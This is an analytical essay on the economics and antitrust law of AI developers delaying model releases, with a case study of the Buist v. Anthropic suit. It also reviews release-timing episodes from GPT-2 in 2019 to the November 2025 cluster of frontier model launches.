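A company needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and a large new model can use far more of them per question than the old one. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company had run out of GPUs, and its $20-a-month subscribers had to wait about a week longer than those paying $200. If a chip earns $4 an hour serving the old model and would earn $3 serving the new one, the company does better to hold the new model back until more chips arrive, whatever its rivals do.

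A company may also delay a new model because it is disappointing. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta didn't blame safety, but a company in that position could be tempted to, since calling a model too dangerous to release sounds better to investors than admitting it is little improvement on the last one.

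A market leader has a further reason to wait. Part of what it earns from a new product replaces what it already earns from the old one, an effect the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1962. Suppose the leader makes 10 from its current model and would make 12 from a better one that costs 3 to launch. With no rival close, launching leaves it with 9 instead of 10, so it waits. If a rival's new model would cut the current model's earnings to 4, launching leaves the leader with 9 instead of 4, so it launches at once.

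A commenter in a 2024 online forum discussion about Anthropic suggested that two leading companies might settle into a stable duopoly by keeping better models in reserve. A newcomer would have to spend perhaps $10 billion to match the best public model. The leaders could then cut their prices or release their reserved models, leaving the newcomer third in a market with no demand for a third product. The commenter compared this to Intel and AMD in processors and Illumina in gene sequencing, which had improvements ready to use against any competitor that became a threat.

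The threat works only if newcomers believe the leaders are holding stronger models in reserve. Suppose a newcomer that spends $10 billion would take in $15 billion in revenue if the leaders had nothing better ready and $2 billion if they did. It stays out if it thinks the chance of a reserve is above about 38 percent. Mills's report of far stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore have discouraged competitors, whatever the employees who spoke to Mills intended.

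One skeptic in the discussion found it hard to believe that a company would raise billions of dollars by promising investors never to release a substantially better product than its main competitor. Another asked why the market would support two leaders rather than one. A further problem is that each leader could use its reserve to take the other's customers, so each must expect the other to hold back too. Two rivals that both keep a reserve are therefore practicing tacit restraint for profit, which requires the same patience and fear of retaliation as restraint for safety. The reserve also hasn't kept out the Chinese developers, who give their models away.

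### Telling restraint from convenience

These explanations make different predictions about what a developer does when a rival releases an equally good model and what the developer loses by waiting until then.

| Reason for waiting | Response to a rival's equal model | Cost of waiting until then |
|---|---|---|
| **Too few chips** | Waits until chips arrive | Little, since it could not have served the customers |
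| **Weak results** | Waits until the model improves | Little |
| **Protecting its current product** | Releases | None |
| **Reserve against newcomers** | Releases | Customers it could have taken from the other leader |
| **Tacit restraint** | Releases | Customers it could have taken from the others |
| **Fear, whatever rivals do** | Waits | Customers it could have taken, and later those it loses |

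A quick answer to a rival's release is therefore poor evidence of tacit restraint, because a leader protecting its own product would behave the same way. What a developer gave up by waiting is more informative. If it had a finished model, enough chips to serve it and a clear chance to win customers, and still waited, then the delay isn't explained by a chip shortage, weak results or Arrow's effect.

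The strongest evidence that a company is sincere is a delay that loses it the lead. A company that holds back a better model while a rival overtakes it is probably afraid of that model. But it also kept waiting after the rival had released, so it was not relying on others to wait, and its delay is weak evidence of tacit restraint.

Tacit restraint for safety differs from a commercial reserve mostly in what the developer does during the wait. A developer worried about harm would test the model, fix weaknesses and give defenders a head start, then release it when that work is done. A developer keeping a reserve would release the model when a newcomer gets close, even if the safety work is unfinished. Outsiders rarely see enough to tell which is happening. Internal emails and launch plans would show the difference, but a lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain them.

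### A bid for favourable rules

David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing that September, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and that they should stop pretending the law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes his warning that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

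Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can profit even from rules that cost them money, if the rules cost their rivals proportionately more. If required audits cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $50 billion in annual sales and half the revenue of one with $100 million.

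Sacks's challenge is a fair test of sincerity, because a company that thinks its model is dangerous can hold it back today without anyone's permission. But the test assumes that a company can wait alone without losing out to its rivals, which isn't true in either the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If two competitors literally did that, they would be making the kind of agreement for which they would want a legal waiver.

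His preference for liability fits the theory better, because liability makes a developer bear more of the harm it causes. In Qi's model, however, liability was not enough on its own. From 9 December 2026, European law will treat standalone software as a product subject to strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence.

Karpf's politics are nearly the opposite, but he has a similar suspicion. He believes Amodei's worry is genuine but ranks below Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them once they got in its way. In his view, outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would either be paid by people invested in the company or earn far less than the employees around them and end up applying for jobs there. Amodei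 compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and can threaten heavy fines.

Sacks wants less government, but Karpf wants more, including tougher enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for US competition law with the Justice Department. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also questioned the companies' sincerity, doubting that they could want more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. President Trump objected on different grounds, asking why the companies would want rules that, if strongly enforced, would bankrupt them. He and Sacks can't both be right about the same rules, because rules that bankrupted the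 leading companies wouldn't entrench them.

The details of a rule would show which of them is closer to the truth. A requirement that falls mainly on small developers fits the capture theory. A freeze on anything better than the best public model would fall mainly on the leader, and a leader that proposed one would be hard to accuse of trying to shut out competitors. Access for evaluators, which Anthropic adopted at once, is a small burden on the company whichever is right. Self-interest also doesn't make restraint unstable, since a company that profits from waiting will wait more reliably than one making a sacrifice, though only while waiting remains profitable.

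### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts apply two standards. Nakedly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead warns that a court could readily see a coordinated pause, in which companies stop development together once a model fails a safety threshold, as a restriction of output, which is a classic antitrust offence.

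Both standards require an agreement. Felstead illustrates this with OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. Assisting the rival would presumably need the rival's consent, which would create an agreement between the two companies.

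Companies that merely behave alike do not break section 1, even if each acts as it does because it expects the others to do the same. In the leading modern case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories, and customers accused them of agreeing to do so. The chief executive of Qwest, one of the companies, had said that entering a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but that this didn't make it right. The Supreme Court still found the complaint inadequate, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory.

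Plaintiffs rarely have a signed contract, so courts let them prove an agreement from circumstances. Courts look for "plus factors", which are facts that are hard to explain unless the companies agreed. These typically include a shared motive, contacts between the companies just before they changed course, and conduct that would have hurt each company if it had acted alone. In a 2015 case about guitar prices, the federal appeals court for the western states said that companies in a concentrated market may watch and follow one another without conspiring. It added that more extreme sacrifices can suggest an agreement, for example when a move is so risky to make alone that no reasonable company would make it without advance assurance.

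That reasoning is awkward for AI companies. The lower S is, the riskier it is for a developer to wait alone. A delay that gives up customers and risks a lead is the clearest sign of restraint rather than convenience, but it is also the kind of delay a plaintiff would most like to show a jury.

An agreement doesn't require a secret meeting either. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on later showings of their films. They largely complied. The Supreme Court held that knowing the scheme called for joint action and going along with it was enough to make each distributor part of an agreement.

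### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for Northern California. The plaintiffs, who live in Florida and California, want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They seek an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages, or three times the proven loss (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

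The complaint relies on no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and same-day statements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis as the acceptances. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and wrote that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted only "Dario is right".

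The plaintiffs then use the request for a waiver against the companies. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need one. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI and two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had by then spent several weeks working together. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's question about legality shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's answer shows they meant to go ahead anyway.

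The public exchange on its own looks like weak evidence of a bargain. Nobody named a model, a date or a rate of progress, and "Dario is right" doesn't commit Musk to anything specific. The clearest promise that Altman matched was to let in evaluators, which does not in itself slow a product down. The companies could also argue, as the telephone companies did, that each had its own reasons for caution. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. That is difficult because they sued six days after the essay and would have to estimate how good a chatbot might otherwise have been.

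Lehane's remark is more dangerous to the companies. It describes weeks of direct work between competitors, the sort of contact that courts treat as a plus factor. This contact may prove little if the companies discussed only how to test models, but if they discussed pace, their restraint would no longer be tacit. The plaintiffs would need the companies' internal records to find out, so much depends on whether the judge lets the case reach discovery.

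*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) described the suit the day after the filing, and none of the four companies had responded publicly by then. Federal rules give a defendant 21 days from formal service to respond, or 60 if it waives service, and large companies usually respond by asking the judge to dismiss the case. A decision on such a request often takes months, so the plaintiffs' theory remains an allegation.

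The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors who hope to gain from the result.

### Signals that look like agreements

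Developers in an assurance game need confidence that the others will wait, but almost everything that would give them this confidence would also help a plaintiff prove they had an agreement. The most useful signal is a public promise to wait if rivals do, because that is exactly what a company in an assurance game wants to do. But this promise also looks like an offer, a rival's matching promise looks like an acceptance, and a release date they all observe looks like the terms. If one company breaks its promise and another responds by releasing its own model, the response looks like enforcement of the agreement.

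This can defeat a useful signal in the earlier assurance game, where a developer waits only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose the developer starts at 60 percent, and an exchange of public statements raises this to 75. That is enough, so it waits. But if the statements also expose a company that waits to an expected legal cost of L, the required confidence becomes

p ≥ (2 + L)/3

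With L at 0.4, the developer must be 80 percent sure that its rival will wait before it will wait too. It isn't that sure, so it releases. The statements have made its rival more trustworthy but have also made waiting less attractive. If L is above 1, the developer will release however confident it is that its rival will wait.

Some signals carry legal risk even if no competitor accepts them. In 2006 the FTC settled charges against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose executives had used a call with investors to tell their only competitor how they proposed to end a price war. The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under the FTC Act without proving that the competitor agreed. European authorities have also acted against one-way announcements. In 2016 fourteen container shipping lines promised the European Commission that they would stop publishing planned general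 price increases, which the Commission suspected of helping them coordinate.

A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a developer to announce only its own decisions, give reasons that would hold even if it had no rivals, and never mention what it hopes rivals will do. OpenAI explained Astra's delay roughly this way, citing its own safety rules. Such statements are the least useful to a rival trying to learn whether OpenAI would keep waiting if the rival did not. This advice is safest for companies that would have waited anyway.

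### Safety as a defence

In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a version of the obvious defence of such restraint, that the companies would be preventing a disaster while an ordinary cartel only raises prices. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court held that the rule of reason does not let companies defend a restraint on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

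An agreement to delay releases because racing is dangerous comes close to that ground. Companies have better arguments for joint testing or shared accident reports, which can improve each company's product without stopping its launch. The law thus leaves more room for cooperation on testing than on release dates, which are what the companies would need to agree on.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published the views of a panel of competition experts on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but that guidance from the authorities would help. One expert thought the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing competition against safety, and feared that if safety could justify a restraint, other social goals would soon follow. Another recalled a long history of industries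 setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third suggested that a standard-setting body could handle the coordination under existing law. At least one was open to an exemption, but only because explicit coordination would otherwise lead down "a slippery slope". The Chamber is a business lobby and did not publish a count, so the answers are better evidence of what specialists find persuasive than of how opinion divides.

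### The waiver

Amodei asked the government only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said officials need not take part in those conversations. The companies seem to have asked Congress and regulators for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they sought a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration criticized the request, as did critics of the industry's power. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

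Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant one to the most powerful companies in history. He thought they would use it to collude.

Felstead points to a narrower tool, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Felstead suggests limiting the amendment to specific dangers and a fixed period, and making it subject to review. A 2015 law already gives an antitrust exemption to companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Companies can also ask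 the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that such existing routes leave companies more room to coordinate than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

The U.S. antitrust authorities could help without a new law. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). But an American waiver would not protect the companies from competition law abroad. Constantin notes in the article on Altman's reply that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only soft safe harbour it has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

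How much a waiver would achieve depends on which game the companies are playing. If each prefers to wait provided the others do too, a conversation could settle the date and assure each company that the others will wait, and none would then gain by breaking the understanding. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would still have the same reason to release after talking. Talks would help there only if the companies could also agree on penalties, and a waiver that covered such an agreement would protect something very close to a cartel.

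### Three cases about the timing of technology

Car and truck makers have been accused of coordinating when, or how far, to introduce new technology. All three cases below concern equipment that reduces pollution.

| Case | Alleged or proven conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **US smog devices, settled 1969** | From 1953, four carmakers and their trade association allegedly agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls | Court order against further collusion, no fine and no admission |
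| **EU trucks, decided 19 July 2016** | From 1997 to 2011, truck makers coordinated list prices, the timing of new emission technologies and the passing on of their cost | Fines of €2.93 billion |
| **EU car emissions, decided 8 July 2021** | From 2009 to 2014, German carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required | Fines of €875 million |

The American case most closely resembles a dispute about release dates. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It alleged that they had shared their pollution-control patents under a joint programme and agreed to install new devices only on a uniform date, so that no company could gain by being early. According to the department, they told California that exhaust controls would not be possible before the 1967 model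 year. In 1964 the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory for 1966 models, and the carmakers then supplied their own in time. The industry had presented the joint programme as a way to clean the air faster, so skeptics of pacing can cite it as a strong example of public-spirited cooperation serving as cover for delay.

In the truck case, the European Commission found that senior managers had met regularly, sometimes at trade fairs, and that from 2004 the companies' German subsidiaries had continued the exchange, mostly by email. It fined Daimler, DAF, Iveco and Volvo/Renault. A sixth company, Scania, refused to settle and received a separate fine of €880 million in 2017. In the 2021 case, the Commission found that the German carmakers had coordinated at regular technical meetings. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed on the size of the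 tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and on how far a car should drive between refills. Their equipment met the legal minimum, but they broke competition law by agreeing not to exceed it.

The 2021 decision is also somewhat reassuring for companies that want to cooperate on safety. The Commission told the carmakers that it did not object to their standardizing the AdBlue filler neck, discussing the fluid's quality or jointly developing dosing software. It objected to the limit on how well each company's product would perform.

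In each case, the companies talked to one another. The truck makers did so for fourteen years, even though they knew one another well, sold similar products and faced public deadlines for each new emission standard that would have made good focal points. This suggests that companies find it hard to coordinate the timing of a new technology by observation alone, at least when they must also settle prices and technical details. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because authorities can prosecute only what they can prove. If other manufacturers delayed a technology just by watching one another, they broke no law, so there would be no case to study.

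Communication also gave each company a new way to defect, which was to report the cartel. MAN revealed the truck cartel to the Commission and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion, and Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel on car emissions. AI companies that secretly agreed to delay releases would have to worry about a rival reporting the agreement as well as about a rival releasing early.

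The equipment in all three cases protected the public, so delaying it did harm, whereas delaying a dangerous AI model might prevent harm. That difference matters a great deal to whether restraint is desirable, but after the engineers' case, American companies can't count on a court to let them argue it.

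## Whether one release brings on the others: 2019 to 2025

How long any restraint lasts depends on how much a developer gains by releasing first and how quickly its rivals follow. Theory alone cannot establish either, but seven episodes between 2019 and 2025 offer some evidence. They range from the earliest, in which two students copied a withheld model, to the latest, in which the industry's largest companies released models within days of one another.

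### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and released only a version with 124 million. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August.

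Other groups also limited their releases. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to release the large version of its model. Researchers in Seattle withheld the bigger versions of a similar model called GROVER. AI21, a start-up, published a model only about as large as the GPT-2 and GROVER versions that anyone could already download. It apparently settled on the focal point described earlier, a model no better than the best one available.

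This restraint was not entirely tacit, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but decided against it after talking with researchers. Leahy may have given up little, since he admitted in an *Addendum* that he had made beginner's mistakes in evaluating his model, so nobody knew how good it was.

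On 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it cost about $50,000, and Google donated the computing. Neither student had worked on language models before. They reasoned that if they could copy GPT-2, many others could too, and that a public copy would help researchers learn to detect machine-written text. They had also tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers with technical questions, but could not reach them. Meanwhile, OpenAI was finding it hard to learn how much progress others had made in copying the model.

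According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought such copies made it pointless to keep withholding GPT-2. OpenAI still waited another 75 days, until 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*, 2019). It said it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models since August. It had announced that plan two days before the students published, so their copy probably didn't change the date. OpenAI also had less reason to worry by then, because it had found no strong evidence of misuse and readers rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72).

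The students won no customers, because there was hardly a market, but they kept some academic credit. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes new interest in the data they had collected. Restraint therefore failed despite a low first-mover advantage, because someone capable of copying the model did not share OpenAI's fear, and there were more such people every year. By 2024, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $20 (Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024).

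### The image generators of 2022

Three years later, OpenAI and Google were both limiting access to programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI showed DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring of 2022, then admitted about 1,000 people a week. In May, Google described Imagen, a rival system that human raters preferred to DALL·E 2, but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. It cited the risk of misuse and the pornography, slurs and stereotypes in the training data. Weak results don't explain the delay, since Imagen looked like the best product of its kind.

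Two much smaller companies moved first. Midjourney opened its generator to everyone in mid-July (*OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API*, 2022). Stability AI then offered Stable Diffusion to researchers and promised a public release soon (*Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*). Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the company first let outsiders use the model, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI released the model publicly on 22 August. People could now run it on their own computers, which Willison called the "one crucial difference" from DALL·E in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022).

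OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits better filters and lessons from real use, and doesn't mention competitors. The larger change had come on 20 July, when OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) said the company would invite a million people over the coming weeks. At the old rate of 1,000 a week, that would have taken 19 years. If a rival prompted this, it was Midjourney, which had opened about a week before, or the expectation of Stable Diffusion, which was still a month away.

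Google barely responded to Stable Diffusion. On 2 November, 72 days after the release, it announced two narrow Imagen demonstrations inside a test app, according to Slashdot's *Google's Text-To-Image AI Model Imagen*. It didn't add image generation to its chatbot until February 2024. Neither Google nor OpenAI published its weights. Solaiman found that large companies had become more closed since GPT-2, and was unsure whether open releases would pressure them to change. Stable Diffusion thus led OpenAI to open its service within weeks but changed little at Google, much as Granovetter's differing thresholds would suggest.

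Going second did OpenAI little visible harm. The number of people using DALL·E doubled from 1.5 million to 3 million in the five weeks after the waitlist ended, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). One user quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) had thought it had "missed the boat". Midjourney's founder said in August 2022 that the company was already profitable. Stability AI, which had given up its lead by releasing its model's weights, soon raised $101 million, but its founder resigned in March 2024 amid reports that the company was short of cash.

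### ChatGPT

Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the public, apart from a restricted demonstration the following year. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. Both companies were still holding back comparable systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

Anthropic's restraint may have helped prompt the release of ChatGPT. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because of them. If that account is right, OpenAI preempted a rival that had decided to wait. Anthropic had kept its model private without saying that it intended to wait, so OpenAI could hear about the model and assume Anthropic would release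 it soon.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of one release ending another company's caution. Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told employees the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because its reputation was at stake. The *New York Times* then reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 it reported that an internal presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that a manager had overruled an internal assessment that Bard wasn't ready.

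Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had wanted this reaction. It launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day after Google's announcement, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

Google may have delayed its chatbot's release to protect its search business rather than out of tacit restraint. Search advertising earned most of its revenue, and a chatbot that gave users direct answers threatened that revenue.

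Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. It said it was now deploying the model because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". This is unusually direct evidence that a developer's release date depended on what its rivals had already released. AI21 had applied roughly the same rule in 2019.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day. It had finished training the model in August 2022, so for seven months it had had a much stronger system than the one behind ChatGPT. In the document published with GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had worried about setting off a race and had asked professional forecasters what would reduce the risk. They suggested waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly. OpenAI did not wait, and it noted that quiet publicity may not help much when anyone can easily try a new capability. Quiet publicity had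 recently made little difference with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had introduced as a modest "research preview".

### Claude 3 and the frontier

On 4 March 2024, Anthropic released the three Claude 3 models and said that the family "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Some observers accused the company of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier of AI.

Anthropic had published no such promise. In its 2023 statement of its views, it said it generally did not publish research on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but this was about research papers. It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which is much weaker than a commitment to stay behind. In an August 2023 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration.

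The stronger version of the promise rests on private conversations. Several outsiders, including at least one investor, recalled that Amodei had led them to believe Anthropic would not release a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier. No recording or document has settled what he said. In a fundraising presentation that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Both accounts could be true if Anthropic planned to train the best model without selling it.

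The dispute shows the risk of relying on tacit understandings. Outsiders believed that a rule existed, but Anthropic had never written it down, and they discovered the disagreement only after a release. A rival relying on the same impression would have been equally surprised.

As far as anyone can tell, Claude 3 did not lead any rival to release a model sooner. Its most powerful version reached the top of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, in late March 2024, and an updated GPT-4 retook first place about two weeks later. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, 70 days after Claude 3, but no evidence has emerged that Claude 3 made it hurry. Google had announced a strong model in February, before Claude 3 came out. The companies were already releasing as fast as they could, so there was little restraint for Anthropic's launch to end.

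### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before answering, and Qi notes that it matched OpenAI's o1 on key tests at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had first offered a model of this kind 130 days earlier.

A week later, as DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, Altman welcomed the competition and wrote, "we will pull up some releases." This was an unusually direct statement by a chief executive that a rival's launch would change his company's release dates.

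R1's effect on release dates is less clear. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks, and OpenAI released it on 31 January. The full version, o3, did not come out until 16 April. R1 may have had more effect on who could use o3-mini, since Altman announced three days after R1's release that free users would get it too. Google, xAI and Anthropic all released new models in February, presumably after months of work that began before R1 came out.

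R1 seems to have changed OpenAI's policy on openness more than its pace. At the end of January, Altman conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing its models. In August, 197 days after R1, it published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed them twice, the second time for more safety tests. OpenAI took those extra weeks even though several Chinese companies were publishing strong open models at the time, which is a small example of restraint under competitive pressure.

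### November 2025 and the "code red"

Four companies announced frontier models over twelve days in November 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Qi describes these releases as the most striking confirmation that rivals release together, but says they took place in six days. Qi's earlier example is even weaker, because it treats GPT-4, the first Gemini and Claude 3 as a cluster although they came out over almost a year.

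Twelve days is still close, though coincidence could explain it. Suppose each of four companies releases one important model at a random moment in every 90-day quarter. All four releases would fall within a twelve-day span in fewer than one quarter in a hundred, and the chance of this happening at least once in three years is about 10 percent. If each company releases every 45 days instead, that chance rises to nearly 80 percent. The estimate therefore depends on which models count as important, and by 2025 the companies were releasing so many that someone looking for a cluster could probably find one.

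The companies also shared a calendar, with American Thanksgiving on 27 November and corporate budgets for the next year being settled. At most, one launch can lead a rival to release a finished model sooner, since a new one can't be built within a week. If the November releases did set one another off, each company had a model nearly ready, and the others held back for only days after the first release. That would fit a model in which companies all wait until one releases and then retaliate immediately, but not the corrected version of Qi's model, in which the second company takes its time.

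What happened next is better documented. On 1 December, Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red" over ChatGPT, and newspapers reported it within a day. Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on major tests, and Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in the autumn. Altman postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. Qi cites reports that employees asked for more time and that managers overruled them.

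OpenAI disputed part of this. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, said that the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week, and that the company had worked on the model for many months. Both accounts could be true, since a company can hurry the last weeks of a long project. Altman also told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. He had an interest in playing down Gemini's effect, but he was also admitting that OpenAI had overestimated it.

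### How much the first mover keeps

The pessimists' best evidence is ChatGPT, which launched less than four months before Claude and Bard. In January 2025, more than two years after its launch, it still received about 87 percent of visits to AI chatbot sites, according to the web-traffic company Similarweb. A year later its share had fallen to about 65 percent, while Gemini's had risen from about 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

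ChatGPT thus kept about three quarters of its share over the year, or about 86 percent per six-month generation. This rate falls between the limits given earlier for a fading lead, so it would tempt a developer with a δ of 0.7 to release but not one with a δ of 0.9. Visits are only a rough stand-in for profit, however.

OpenAI's lead was much less durable among businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 32 percent. By these estimates, Anthropic, which held back its chatbot in 2022, was the leading supplier to businesses three years later. Menlo has a financial interest in that conclusion, but the direction of the change is not in serious doubt.

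Menlo found that only 11 percent of the companies it surveyed had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A leader can lose share even when few customers switch, because the market is growing. Spending rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. If a leader with half of the market kept every customer but won only 15 percent of the new spending, its share would fall to about 30 percent. So Qi is probably right that business customers are hard to dislodge, but in a market growing this fast, most of the valuable customers have not yet chosen a supplier.

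Many companies also buy from several suppliers at once. In a 2025 survey of 100 technology executives, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 37 percent used five or more models. It also found that companies were becoming more reluctant to switch models because they had spent months adapting their agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) to a particular one. The first-mover advantage may therefore grow as companies rely more on agents.

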